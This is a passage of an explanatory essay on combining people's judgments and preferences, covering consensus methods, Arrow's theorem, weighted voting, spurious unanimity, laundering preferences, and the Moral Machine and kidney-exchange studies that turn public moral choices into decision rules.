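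The anthropologists Kimball Romney and Susan Weller and the psychologist William Batchelder developed a similar method in 1986, called *cultural consensus analysis*. An anthropologist who studies an unfamiliar society doesn't know the answers to her own questions or which informants to trust. If the informants share one set of answers, she can use how often they agree with each other to estimate those answers and how well each informant knows them. Romney and his colleagues tried this on a general-knowledge quiz, and their estimates of how much each student knew were close to the students' real scores. They also interviewed women in Guatemala, who shared a set of answers about which illnesses are contagious, but not about which are "hot" or "cold", a traditional classification that guides treatment.

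The anthropologist learns what the group believes, which is the right answer for the name of a ceremony but may be wrong about contagion. If she had interviewed Athenians in Plato's time, she would probably have found strong agreement that harming one's enemies is just, and by her method she would have judged Socrates a poor informant because he disagreed.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

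Both methods depend on people making their mistakes independently. Suppose Asha, Ben and Cal all copy their answers from the same handbook. Asha copies correctly 90% of the time, Ben 80% and Cal 70%, and their copying slips are independent. They will agree on 74%, 66% and 62% of the questions, as before, and the calculation will again give accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. But these figures now measure how accurately each of them copies. If the handbook is right 60% of the time, Asha is right only 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58% of the time, Ben 56% and Cal 54%. If the handbook is right 20% of the time, all three are usually wrong. Asking more questions wouldn't help, because the agreement rates would stay the same.

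The ten officials from the same hospital wards are in this position. They have all heard from patients who believe that screening saved them, and this shared experience plays the same role as the handbook.

In 2017 Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy published a method that can sometimes find the right answer when most people are wrong. Each person gives an answer and predicts how many other people will give each answer. The method then selects the *surprisingly popular* answer, the one that more people give than the group predicted.

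Their best-known example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but many people think it is Philadelphia because that city is large and famous. Those who say yes expect most others to agree with them. Those who know the capital is Harrisburg also expect most others to say yes, because they know the mistake is easy to make. So the group overestimates how many will say yes, and "no" is surprisingly popular. Across questions that included state capitals, general knowledge, the prices of artworks and doctors' diagnoses of skin lesions, the researchers reported that choosing the surprisingly popular answer led to about a fifth fewer errors than majority voting.

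An example with invented numbers shows why the method works. Suppose 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 65% would say yes if it weren't. Everyone knows these percentages, but nobody is certain whether Philadelphia is the capital, so each person predicts a yes vote somewhere between 65% and 90%. Since Philadelphia isn't the capital, 65% say yes, which is lower than the average prediction. If it were, 90% would say yes, which is higher. Either way, the right answer gets more votes than people expect.

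So this method doesn't require independent errors, but it does require people to have roughly the same accurate idea of how opinion would divide if each answer were true, and to differ only in their evidence about which answer is true. Suppose someone asks a hundred doctors from the officials' hospitals whether screening saved most of the patients it led into treatment. In the fictional programme it saved five out of twenty, so the right answer is no. Seventy doctors say yes and thirty say no, and on average they predict that 85 will say yes. "No" is surprisingly popular because the thirty know about overdiagnosis and also know that their colleagues tend to overlook it. If no doctor had thought about overdiagnosis, nearly all of them would have said yes and expected the others to do the same, so the mistake would not have shown up in their predictions.

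A misinformed minority can also make the method give a wrong answer. If 10% of people believe a conspiracy theory and the average prediction is that 5% do, the theory is surprisingly popular because people underestimated how many believe it, even though the believers have no better evidence than anyone else.

### When tastes differ

All three methods assume that each question has a single right answer for everybody. Suppose the host applied the surprisingly popular method to dessert, where there is no such answer. Eighteen of her thirty guests, or 60%, asked for lemon tart. If the guests had predicted on average that 75% would ask for it, mousse would be more popular than predicted, and she would serve a dessert that most of them didn't choose.

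Dawid and Skene's method has a similar problem with questions about how to live. Suppose Asha, Ben and a third person, Dora, compare a thousand pairs of lives like Hannah's and Leo's. Asha and Ben both care mainly about enjoyment, and they agree on 82% of the pairs. Dora cares about achievement and applies her standard without error. The more enjoyable life is also the one with more achievement in exactly half the pairs, so Dora agrees with each of the others 50% of the time. Her score multiplied by either of theirs is therefore 2 × 0.5 − 1 = 0. Asha's and Ben's scores can't be zero, because they agree with each other more than half the time, so Dora's must be. By this calculation, she is no more accurate than a coin toss.

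With more people, the disagreement might at least become visible. If fifty people cared about enjoyment and fifty about achievement, an anthropologist using cultural consensus analysis could notice that no single set of answers fits everyone, as with the Guatemalan women's views on hot and cold illnesses. She could then divide the hundred into two groups and estimate how consistently each person applies their own group's standard. That would let her tell a member of the achievement group that one of their answers doesn't fit the rest. But she would get the same two groups whether one half had the right standard and the other half shared a mistake about what makes a life good, or the two halves had different tastes and nobody was mistaken.

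## What aggregation methods assume about mistakes

An anthropologist who finds that half a society judges lives by enjoyment and half by achievement can just report both views, but a committee has to reach one decision. The rule it uses assumes that members disagree either because they want different things or because they are giving imperfect reports about one right answer, and only the second assumption implies that someone is mistaken.

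### Interests and judgments

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* lists votes, preferences, judgments and welfare among the things that the field combines. In 1977 Amartya Sen argued that economists were using one framework for two different tasks, combining people's interests (what would be good for each of them) and combining their judgments about what would be best overall. According to *Individual judgments and social choice in Sen's idea of justice and democracy* (Gilardone and Baujard, 2013), Sen thought that the standard framework, which Kenneth Arrow built, was inadequate for combining interests.

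Even when no voter is mistaken, a vote can leave out how much each person has and stands to lose, as in an example Sen used about dividing a cake. Suppose one person has 10% of the cake and two others have 45% each. Someone proposes taking 8% from the person with the least and giving 4% to each of the others. The two who would gain vote for it, and it passes by 2 to 1. All three are right about their own interests, so there are no mistakes to correct, but the vote records only who prefers which division.

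Now suppose we ask three judges, none of whom will get any cake, which division is fairer, and two choose the more equal one. If there is a fact about which division is fairer, we can sensibly ask how likely those two are to be right.

The health panel's votes look more like judgments than expressions of self-interest, because its members are choosing for other people. But a member with lung disease may be voting partly in his own interest, and nobody could tell that from his ballot.

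### Arrow's theorem

Arrow's theorem, published in 1951, concerns rules that turn people's rankings of three or more options into one ranking for the group. Arrow wanted such a rule to meet four conditions.

- It works for every possible combination of rankings, and the group's ranking covers all the options without cycles.
- If everyone ranks one option above another, the group does too.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two. Economists call this the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*.
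- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose preferences always become the group's preferences, whatever anyone else wants.

He proved that no rule meets all four. Majority voting on each pair of options fails the first. Young (1994), in *Optimal Group Decisions*, uses Condorcet's example of sixty people voting on three options, and supposes that the options are ways to reduce crime. Hiring more police beats longer prison sentences by 33 to 27, longer sentences beat training for ex-convicts by 42 to 18, and training beats more police by 35 to 25. The group's preferences form a cycle, though no individual's do.

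Condorcet's contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda proposed a rule that avoids cycles by awarding points. With three candidates, each voter gives two points to her favourite and one to her second choice. In another of Condorcet's examples, 81 people rank Peter, Paul and Jack. Paul gets 109 points, Peter 101 and Jack 33, so Paul wins. Yet 41 of the 81 prefer Peter to Paul, so Peter would win if Jack had not stood. Borda's rule therefore fails the third condition.

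Arrow's theorem applies to rankings whether they express wishes or judgments. But its Pareto condition requires the group to follow a unanimous preference even if everyone is mistaken.

### Votes as evidence of one ranking

Young contrasts two views of disagreement. On the "relativist" view, people disagree because they have different values, and a voting rule should find a fair compromise. On the "rationalist" view, which Condorcet held, there is a true ranking that voters sometimes misperceive, and a rule should find the ranking most likely to be true.

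Condorcet's jury theorem covers votes between two options. Young extends the idea to three by assuming that every voter has the same chance, above one half, of ordering any given pair correctly, and that all these judgments are independent. We can then score each possible ranking by counting the pairwise votes that match it.

For example, the ranking "police, sentences, training" agrees with 100 votes: 33 for police over sentences, 42 for sentences over training and 25 for police over training. The ranking "sentences, training, police" agrees with 42 + 35 + 27 = 104 votes, more than any other ranking. If each judgment has a 0.6 chance of being right, the votes are about five times as likely if the second ranking is true as if the first is, because (0.6 ÷ 0.4)⁴ ≈ 5. In effect, the rule breaks the cycle by overruling the narrowest majority, the one for police over sentences.

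Arrow's theorem still applies to this rule. If the voters dropped training from the list, police would beat sentences by 33 to 27, which reverses their order. But Young shows that the rule meets a weaker form of the independence condition, under which options next to each other in the final ranking keep their order when the voters drop the rest.

The same rule appeals to relativists. The mathematician John Kemeny proposed measuring the distance between two rankings by the number of pairs they order differently. The ranking with the smallest total distance from everyone's ballots is the one that agrees with the most votes, so Young recommends it as a compromise too. If all voters are equally reliable, we may not need to decide whether they are stating values or estimating a fact.

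Young imagines a central bank whose five members vote on whether interest rates need to rise to keep inflation on target. Two members have been right 90% of the time, and three have been right 60% of the time. When some voters are more reliable than others, as here, the best way to find the correct answer is to weight each vote by the logarithm of *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), where *p* is the voter's chance of being right. Each of the two better forecasters' votes then counts about 5.4 times as much as each of the others'.

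Suppose the two better forecasters vote for a rise and the other three vote against it. The rise loses 3 to 2 on a simple count. But if a rise was as likely to be needed as not before the vote, the odds that it is needed are now (9 × 9) ÷ (1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5), or 24 to 1. If the same five people were choosing a restaurant for the staff dinner, their records on inflation would be no reason to overrule the three. The bank can weight its members' votes because inflation figures eventually show who was right, but the health panel has no such record for judgments about how deaths compare with breathlessness.

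The best rule also depends on how people make mistakes and on whether we want to find the best option or the full ranking. Conitzer and Sandholm (2012), in *Common voting rules as maximum likelihood estimators*, describe votes as noisy perceptions of a correct outcome, and we need a model of the noise to work out which outcome is most likely. Young (1988), in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*, points out that Condorcet's method finds the most likely ranking, but Borda's rule is sometimes better at identifying the single best option.

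People who choose an aggregation rule for other reasons may adopt its assumptions about mistakes without noticing. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the usual methods of training AI models on human ratings treat conflicting ratings as noise around one truth, and that under idealised conditions the result matches Borda's ranking.

### Nine voters

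Suppose nine people rank three programmes. Four rank A over B over C, three rank B over C over A, and two rank C over B over A. An official says that the three who put B first are mistaken. This table shows how the programmes compare if she counts their ballots as cast, removes them, or replaces them with the rankings she thinks those voters would have if they understood the programmes.

| The three ballots | A against B | A against C | B against C | Winner |
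|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as cast | 4–5 | 4–5 | 7–2 | B |
| Removed | 4–2 | 4–2 | 4–2 | A |
| Replaced with C over B over A | 4–5 | 4–5 | 4–5 | C |

Any of the programmes can win, depending on how the official handles the supposed mistake. Even if the three voters are mistaken, it doesn't follow that she should remove their ballots. A voter who has misread a table still has a view about what matters, and removing the ballot discards that view along with the error.

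Removing a ballot is also an odd way to treat it as evidence, because it gives the ballot a weight of zero. Under Young's formula, a ballot gets that weight only if the voter is right exactly half the time. If the three are wrong more than half the time, their votes are evidence for the opposite conclusion, and the official should count them in reverse.

If the three voters are slightly less reliable than the others, the official should give their ballots slightly less weight, but even that can change the winner. A beats both rivals if each of the three ballots counts for less than two-thirds of a vote. If the other six voters are right 60% of the time, A wins when the three are right 56% of the time. To detect that gap of four percentage points, the official would need to test the voters on hundreds of questions with known answers.

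So we have to ask why the official thinks these three people are mistaken. If they misread the figures, she can show them the figures and let them vote again, and the new rankings will be their own. If she is relying on their past errors, she can publish the record. But if she thinks they are mistaken because she thinks A is the best programme, her own opinion has decided the result, and she didn't need to hold a vote.

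### When everyone agrees and someone is wrong

Arrow's second condition is a version of the *Pareto principle*, which says that if everyone prefers one option to another, so should society. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, challenge it with the example of two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel at dawn in which the loser will die. Either could back out, but each wants to fight because he expects to win.

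Suppose each man values winning at 1, not fighting at 0 and dying at −5, and thinks he has a 90% chance of winning. Each then values the duel at 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4, so both prefer it to not fighting. But their chances of winning must add up to 100%, so at least one is overestimating his own. An onlooker can work this out without any view about honour or the value of a life. But she needs to know why the men want to fight, because a man who would fight for his honour even if he expected to lose isn't relying on a forecast.

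Suppose everyone in a region wants to leave a larger union. Half want open borders and think leaving will open them, while the other half want closed borders and think leaving will close them. At least half are wrong about what will happen, and we can say so without deciding whether open borders are good. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, calls this kind of agreement *spurious unanimity*. He objects that the Pareto principle applies in the same way whether people share their reasons or only their conclusion.

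Broome's farmers are also unanimous for conflicting reasons, since each expects the river to flood the other side. Broome doesn't call any of them misinformed, because he assumes that a one-off flood has no correct probability. Someone could assume the same about the outcome of the duel. Even so, the two men can't both survive, and no single forecast would make both of them want to fight.

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler propose that society should follow a unanimous preference only when the choice involves beliefs that everyone shares. They show that society can then adopt a weighted sum of its members' values and an average of their beliefs. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, instead ask whether some shared belief would give everyone a reason to agree. The duel fails this test because each man would need more than a five-in-six chance of winning. A swap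 of an apple for a pear passes if one person prefers pears and the other prefers apples.

The test rules out conflicting beliefs but not conflicting tastes, on the ground that "tastes cannot be wrong". Parfit would deny this, since he thought it irrational not to care about pain on future Tuesdays. So the method can detect the duellists' error without a theory of the good, but like Bernheim's definition, it assumes that final preferences contain no errors.

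People can also share a belief and still be mistaken. Suppose a patient has one of three equally likely conditions, and a drug cures the first and third but makes the second worse. One doctor's test rules out the third condition, and another doctor's test rules out the first. Each doctor thinks the drug has a 50% chance of working and considers that good enough to prescribe it. Because they agree on both the choice and the chance that it will work, the drug should be prescribed under the restricted Pareto principle. But the two tests together show that the patient has the second condition, which the drug would make worse.

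*Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) makes this objection in general terms. A unanimous preference can satisfy the restricted principle and still conflict with what everyone would want after pooling their information. The paper adds that a planner who knew enough about people's beliefs to apply the restricted principle would also know enough to pool their information.

### Filtering preferences before counting them

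Some philosophers and economists would exclude certain preferences even if they involve no false beliefs. The economist John Harsanyi, a utilitarian, wanted social decisions to give equal weight to everyone's preferences. But he proposed counting the preferences people would have if they knew the facts, reasoned carefully and were calm, and he excluded antisocial preferences, such as those that come from sadism, envy or malice. He argued that we take other people's wishes into account out of goodwill towards them, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help him hurt another.

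Knowing the facts and reasoning carefully would correct mistakes like Ruth's, but might not remove malice. A sadist may know exactly how much his victim will suffer and have consistent preferences. To exclude his preference, Harsanyi needs a moral standard, which he states openly.

The philosopher Robert Goodin called this kind of filtering "laundering preferences" and defended it. He suggested that people do some of it themselves, because those who have to justify their wishes in public will often drop the ones they would be ashamed to admit. This would reduce the need for an official to do it. But people can also keep the wish and give a better reason for it.

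Suppose a hundred residents vote on whether a hostel may open in their town, and 55 vote against it. An official decides that twenty of the 55 object only because they dislike the people who would live there. She excludes them, and the hostel wins by 45 to 35. A second official listens to the same twenty people and decides that fifteen are worried about noise. He excludes only the other five, and the hostel loses by 50 to 45. Both officials apply Harsanyi's standard but get opposite results because they disagree about people's motives.

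A critic could conclude that the filter, rather than the vote, decides the outcome. The objection is serious when the vote is close, but an official who refuses to filter also affects the result. Without a filter, the hostel loses by 55 to 45, and if the first official is right about the twenty, it loses because of their dislike. A stated standard would at least let the residents argue about whether she has applied it properly.

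Broader filters are easier to apply because they require fewer guesses about motives. An official could count only people's preferences about their own lives. This rule would exclude all malice towards others, but it would also exclude all twelve votes on the health panel, whose members are choosing programmes for other people.

### Counting without correction

One argument for leaving preferences uncorrected is that people's right to a vote doesn't depend on being correct. The residents have a say about the hostel because they will live with the decision. A resident who is shown by an official to be mistaken about noise still has to live near the hostel, so he keeps his claim to a vote. Estlund's point that knowing better doesn't by itself entitle someone to be in charge supports the same conclusion.

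Sen has a related complaint about *welfarism*, the view that only people's utility matters in judging a situation. An outside evaluator may choose which notion of utility to count, and so replace a person's view with his own. Yet welfarism's defenders, as Gilardone and Baujard explain, say that it respects each person's authority over her own life. Sen wants the people involved to evaluate the situation themselves, each from her own position. He doesn't think their judgments are always reliable or should stay fixed, so his view leaves room for argument and changes of mind.

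Another argument is that the official who makes the corrections may be biased. Five of the nine voters preferred B to A. If she removes any two of those five, A beats both rivals. People often make factual mistakes, so if she looks hard enough she can probably find two of the five who made one, and probably two of A's supporters as well. She can favour A without being dishonest, just by examining the arguments for B more closely, as people tend to do with arguments they dislike.

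These arguments have less force when votes are meant only as evidence. The central bank can give more weight to members who forecast better without denying the others anything they are entitled to, as long as the public record shows who forecasts better. On the health panel, the argument from equal standing applies more directly to patients than to members, who won't have to live with the result. But members may represent patients, so an official who removes members' votes may also deprive patients of a say.

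Counting without correction also has drawbacks. It lets the duel go ahead, and it may give Ruth a programme she wouldn't want if she knew what it did. It also doesn't settle which rule to use. If the nine voters count only first choices, A wins with four votes to B's three and C's two, although nobody has removed or changed a ballot. A chair who prefers A could therefore choose this rule and get the same result that the official got by finding mistakes.

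Giving people the facts before they vote would help with Ruth's problem and leave the decision to her. Someone still has to choose which facts to present, but the voters can question them, which they can't do once an official has removed their ballots.

### Arrow's theorem within one person

The economists who proposed consumer autonomy point out that Arrow's conditions also apply to one person whose choices vary with context. Each context replaces a voter, and the person's welfare replaces the group's ranking.

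Suppose Joe ranks fruit over yoghurt over cake at breakfast, yoghurt over cake over fruit at lunch, and cake over fruit over yoghurt at dinner. He prefers fruit to yoghurt in two of the three contexts, yoghurt to cake in two, and cake to fruit in two. If we let the majority of contexts decide what is best for him, we get a cycle.

Arrow's conditions become requirements on a theory of welfare. The theory should give a complete and consistent ranking whatever pattern Joe's choices follow. If he chooses one food over another in every context, the theory should rank that food as better for him. Its ranking of fruit against cake should depend only on his choices between those two, and no single context should always determine the ranking.

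Economists give up different conditions. Those who look for the choices Joe would make without biases give up non-dictatorship, because they let one ideal context determine the ranking. Bernheim gives up the requirement that the ranking be complete. Kahneman's proposal to add up moments of pleasure and pain gives up unanimity, since it could rank fruit above cake for bringing Joe more pleasure overall, even if Joe always chose cake.

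The economists who make this comparison conclude that a person's choices may combine into one ranking only if the choices don't conflict much. They would therefore study errors before welfare.

Joe's problem is easier than a committee's in one way, because he can let one context decide without wronging anyone. A committee shouldn't have a dictator partly because its other members have a claim to be heard, but Joe at breakfast and Joe at lunch are the same person. The smoker lets one context decide when he gives his cigarettes to a friend, and he stands by that decision whether or not he is craving a cigarette. Joe could do the same by ordering all his meals at breakfast. But which context he picks as dictator may depend on the context he is in when he picks it.

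## Decision systems built from people's moral choices

A program that decides which patient gets a kidney, or which way a car swerves when its brakes fail, needs its aggregation rule in advance, whereas a committee can discuss an unusual case when it comes up. From 2016 onwards, several research groups collected people's choices in such cases, and some turned them into working rules. A designer can treat a recorded choice as a wish to satisfy, as evidence about what is right, or as a vote by someone with the authority to decide. The difference matters most when the choice rests on error, because the designer can discount it if it is evidence but must still count it if it is a vote.

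### Swerve or stay

The largest collection of moral choices came from the Moral Machine, a website that showed people a self-driving car with failed brakes and asked which of two groups it should kill. In one crash, the car could stay on course and kill three elderly people crossing against the signal, or swerve and kill the man, woman and boy inside. Each session had 13 crashes. The site varied nine factors, including the number of victims, their age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

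People most strongly preferred sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to be spared than old ones. If every crash had been a choice between a young group and an old one, people would have spared the young about three times in four. They had weaker preferences for sparing women over men and executives over homeless people. Nearly half a million users also answered questions about themselves, and none of the nine preferences reversed with differences in age, sex, education, income, politics or religion.

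Awad and colleagues argue that the public may refuse to use cars whose rules it rejects, and that a government that gives children no special protection should expect a backlash when a car kills one. They don't conclude that governments must do what these people chose. They use the choices as evidence of how the public will react, and for that purpose there is no reason to correct them, because someone who misunderstands how the car works may be just as angry as someone who understands it.

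### One set of weights from 1.3 million voters

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used Moral Machine data to build a system that could make ethical choices for a self-driving car. They write that the main obstacle to automating ethical decisions is the lack of a formal statement of the true ethical principles, and they propose a four-step method that combines people's opinions instead.

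1. Collect comparisons. They had 18,254,285 from 1,303,778 voters, or about 14 each.
2. Fit a model to each voter. The model describes each outcome by 23 features, such as the number of girls or dogs involved, gives each feature a weight and adds up the results. The voter usually picks the outcome with the higher score, but with some randomness.
3. Average all the voters' weights to get a single model.
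4. When a crash is unavoidable, use the averaged model to work out how the voters would rank the available outcomes, and apply a voting rule to those rankings.

They prove that, with models of this kind, most common voting rules accept the outcome with the highest average score. So the car only has to add up some weights, rather than hold an election in a split second. The choice of rule could change the winner among the nine voters who ranked three programmes, but it can't here, because the third step has already replaced the voters' disagreements with one set of weights. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems*, a 2022 follow-up, also finds many well-known rules that suit this method, but leaves open whether people could gain by lying about their preferences or voting several times.

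Noothigattu and colleagues tested the averaging by comparing its results with those of Borda's rule applied to a sample of the individual voters' models. The two methods produced the same winner in 98.2% of test cases with two outcomes and 95.1% of cases with ten. Averaging therefore loses little of what is in the fitted models, but the test didn't measure how well those models describe the voters. In a separate simulation with twenty invented voters, models fitted to 30 comparisons per voter produced the right winner 84.3% of the time. The real voters had each made fewer than half that many comparisons.

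The system's designers admit that users may have been poorly informed or hurried, but believe that much of the resulting noise cancels out. They also quote an earlier suggestion by Vincent Conitzer and others that "idiosyncratic moral mistakes made by individual humans are washed out in the aggregate". Both groups treat the choices as evidence. Their claims are plausible for someone who clicks at random, since his weights will tend towards zero. But averaging would preserve a shared mistake, such as most users assuming that airbags would save the passengers when the site says that they will die.

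In a related project with 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, the voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees. They compared organisations that might receive donated food, and many answered up to 100 questions. Models built from their answers predicted their choices with roughly 90% accuracy. These voters knew more about the decision than the website's users did, and they had a better claim to make it because they gave, carried or received the food.

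### Sixty voters against forty

Michael Feffer, Hoda Heidari and Zachary Lipton object to this kind of averaging in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023). Suppose sixty of a hundred voters would spare a pedestrian over a passenger, forty would do the opposite, and all are equally consistent. If we give each of the sixty a weight of 1 and each of the forty a weight of −1, the average is 0.2, so the car will spare the pedestrian in every crash of this kind and the forty will never get their way.

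Whether the forty have a complaint depends on what the choices represent. If one answer is right and the majority is more likely to have found it, the car should follow the majority every time, because siding with the forty in 40% of crashes would mean choosing the answer less likely to be right in those crashes. But if the choices are wishes, or votes by people with an equal claim to a say, it seems unfair for forty people in a hundred to lose a thousand times in a row.

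Averaging can also favour a minority. The model assumes the same amount of randomness in everyone's judgments, so people who answer more consistently get larger weights. Suppose the sixty choose the pedestrian only 60% of the time, which gives each a weight of about 0.25, while the forty choose the passenger 98% of the time, which gives each about −2.05. The average is (60 × 0.25 − 40 × 2.05) ÷ 100 = −0.67, so the car spares the passenger. This might be reasonable if consistent people were better judges or cared more about the outcome, but someone can be consistent because he applies a crude rule without looking at the details.

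### A rule against counting age

Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving tried to state a standard instead of collecting people's choices. Its June 2017 report, *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving*, set out twenty rules. When an accident is unavoidable, the ninth rule strictly prohibits any distinction based on personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. According to the law firm Bird & Bird, in *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*, the federal government adopted an action plan that August to implement the rules.

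The ninth rule conflicts with the preference for sparing the young, one of the three strongest that the Moral Machine recorded, and with the weaker preference for sparing women. The preferences for sparing humans over animals and for sparing more people fit the commission's rules better. The seventh rule puts human life above animals and property, and under the ninth, general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable.

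The commission allows such programming because it could reduce every road user's risk equally. Suppose a car must sometimes hit either one person or a group of three, and nobody knows in advance where they will be standing. Everyone is three times as likely to be in the group as to be alone, so a car that hits the single person lowers everyone's risk. A policy of sparing the young doesn't reduce everyone's risk equally, because a woman of seventy already knows that it will count against her. The policy could treat people equally over a whole life if it also protected them when they were young, but today's seventy-year-olds were young before such cars existed.

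But the commission's standard is incomplete. The commission forbids offsetting victims against one another, and it does not accept that equal risk would allow a car to sacrifice one person to save several. It says that saving as many people as possible may be reasonable when several are already in danger, but its members didn't reach agreement on this. Under its eighth rule, decisions between one human life and another depend on the actual situation and can't be clearly standardised. The commission here resembles the official on the health panel, who trusts her judgment of cases more than any formula.

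Noothigattu and colleagues' system can accommodate a rule like the ninth because it chooses only when the law doesn't settle the matter. They also question whether gender and profession should affect who lives. Someone could obey the ban by removing those features from the model, without having to show that everyone who wants to spare a child is mistaken. A person might reasonably prefer that the child survive and still agree that a manufacturer must not act on that preference.

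### Weights for kidney patients

A patient who needs a kidney may have a relative who is willing to donate but incompatible. In a kidney exchange, such pairs swap donors, and a computer looks for the set of swaps that allows the most transplants. Sometimes several sets tie for the most. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, used public judgments to choose between them.

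The researchers first asked 100 people which features of patients an allocation policy morally should or should not consider. Age was the most common suggestion, with 80 answers in favour and 10 against, but the researchers had mentioned it as an example. Health-related behaviour and general health came next. The researchers then described eight imaginary patients. Each was 30 or 70 years old, had drunk alcohol rarely or heavily before diagnosis, and had either skin cancer in remission or no other major health problem. A new group of 289 people compared every pair of patients.

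The researchers used the *Bradley-Terry model* to turn these answers into scores. If two patients have scores *p* and *q*, the model predicts that a randomly chosen respondent will pick the first with probability *p* ÷ (*p* + *q*). The table shows four of the eight patients.

| Patient | How often people picked this patient | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 30, rarely drank, no other major illness | 94.0% | 1.000 |
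| 30, rarely drank, cancer in remission | 76.8% | 0.236 |
| 70, rarely drank, no other major illness | 56.1% | 0.070 |
| 70, drank heavily, cancer in remission | 6.4% | 0.003 |

The first patient's score is more than four times the second's, which means that about 81% of people would pick her, not that saving her is four times as important. The scores measure agreement rather than how much people think is at stake. If everybody thought she had a very slightly better claim, everybody would pick her, and the gap between the scores would be enormous.

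This matters less when the scores only break ties. Freedman and colleagues ran twenty simulations of five years of kidney exchanges. The ordinary program matched about 62% of patients of every type. The new one matched about the same share overall but matched the highest-scoring type nearly twice as often as the lowest-scoring. Almost all the change affected pairs whose blood types are hard to match, such as those with a type O patient. Replacing the scores with nearly equal ones in the same order hardly changed the results.

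The researchers link their method to work that treats voting as a way to estimate an underlying truth. But they say that a real exchange should involve patients, donors, surgeons and other stakeholders, and they don't recommend using the weights they found. These stakeholders, like the food charity's voters, may know more than strangers in a survey, and they also have a better claim to a say.

### Asking the same question ten times

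All of these systems assume that a person's answer today is a good guide to her answer next week. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested this by asking people to choose between kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, six of which were repeated in every session with the patients and their features in a different order. The larger of two studies kept only the 52 of its 82 recruits who had answered at least 300 questions.

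On the three comparisons where nearly everyone chose the same patient, people gave their own usual answer at least 99% of the time on average. On the three controversial comparisons, they departed from their usual answer about 12 to 14% of the time. Only five of the 52 people never changed their answer to any of the six comparisons.

Haste doesn't seem to explain why people changed their answers, since the less usual answers took longer on average (for example, 13.7 seconds against 9.1 for one comparison). People changed their answers most when their other choices implied that the two patients had almost equal claims. Someone who does this may have exact priorities but apply them imperfectly. Or, as Thoma's work suggests, their priorities may be too vague to settle a close case, so neither answer would be a mistake.

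If the changes are random, they should narrow a majority but not reverse it. Suppose 70 of a hundred people usually favour one patient and 30 the other, and everyone gives their less usual answer 14% of the time. The first patient will get about 70 × 0.86 + 30 × 0.14 = 64 votes. A model of one person has no such protection, especially if each question is asked only once. Some systems choose each new question based on earlier answers. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) warns that how well this works depends on what the designers assume about people's preferences and how much the answers vary.

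The models may also add errors. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. With one type of model, models of two sessions from the same person agreed on about 80% of pairs on average, while models of two different people agreed on about 73%. The researchers also simulated people who always gave the kidney to whoever had waited longest and considered other features only to break ties. Models of these consistent people agreed from session to session on only about 89% of pairs, so the modelling could account for more than half of the disagreement between a real person's sessions.

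More recently, researchers have asked whether such models have the right form. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) reports interviews with 20 members of the public about how they thought kidneys ought to be allocated. It warns that models that don't capture how people make moral decisions can be less accurate and lose people's trust. For example, someone who always puts waiting time first doesn't weigh it against the number of dependants. A model that adds up weighted features might predict most of her choices but, in an unusual case, break her rule by giving the kidney to a patient who has waited less time.

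### Correcting ignorance, confusion and bias

Jana Schaich Borg, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Vincent Conitzer, who all worked on the kidney studies, propose that designers correct people's moral judgments for ignorance, confusion and bias. Designers would then be aiming for a kind of idealised preference, and they would need a different standard for each correction.

Mistakes caused by ignorance are the easiest to correct. Freedman and colleagues suggest that people who set real priorities should be able to ask experts about, for instance, the outlook for someone with skin cancer in remission. A respondent who had expected the cancer to return could then answer again, using her own view of how much survival matters. The designer needs the medical facts and some idea of which are relevant, but doesn't need a theory of who deserves a kidney.

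However, it isn't always clear that ignorance is the problem. Based on the fitted scores, about 70% of people would choose a young patient with cancer in remission over an otherwise healthy young patient who used to drink heavily. Some may think the former drinker will damage the new kidney, which an expert could confirm or deny. Others may think he is to blame for his illness, and a better forecast wouldn't change their minds. The comparisons don't show which reason each respondent had, so the designer would have to ask them.

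A designer can call someone confused only by a standard that she accepts. If she says that waiting time should always come first and then overlooks it, the designer can point this out. It is harder to correct someone who changes her answer in a close case. In the larger study by Boerstler and colleagues, people had to confirm each choice in a window, and they went back in fewer than 2% of the repeated cases, so they rarely noticed a slip at once. The designer could trust each person's more usual answer, assuming that departures from it are errors, or the answers that took longer, assuming that they involved more thought. These two rules will often conflict, since the less usual answers were slower on average. Both rules are normative assumptions, even though neither specifies who should get the kidney.

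Freedman and colleagues rely on people's own general views to address bias. Most of their respondents didn't think race was an acceptable reason to favour a patient, so the researchers left it out of the patient descriptions. This reduces a bias that people themselves reject, although the researchers warn that subtler biases could remain. The respondents supply the standard for judging their choices, much as the smoker does for judging his craving.

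That method doesn't work for a bias that people endorse. Far more respondents wanted age to count than wanted to exclude it, so a designer who removes only what people disown will keep age as a factor, while one who applied the German commission's ninth rule to kidneys would remove it. A designer might have good reasons not to apply the rule, since it concerns harm that a car inflicts, and a kidney exchange chooses between patients who are already ill. But he can't decide whether favouring the young is a bias without taking a view on whether a patient's age is a good reason to give her the kidney.

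## Human ratings in the training of AI models

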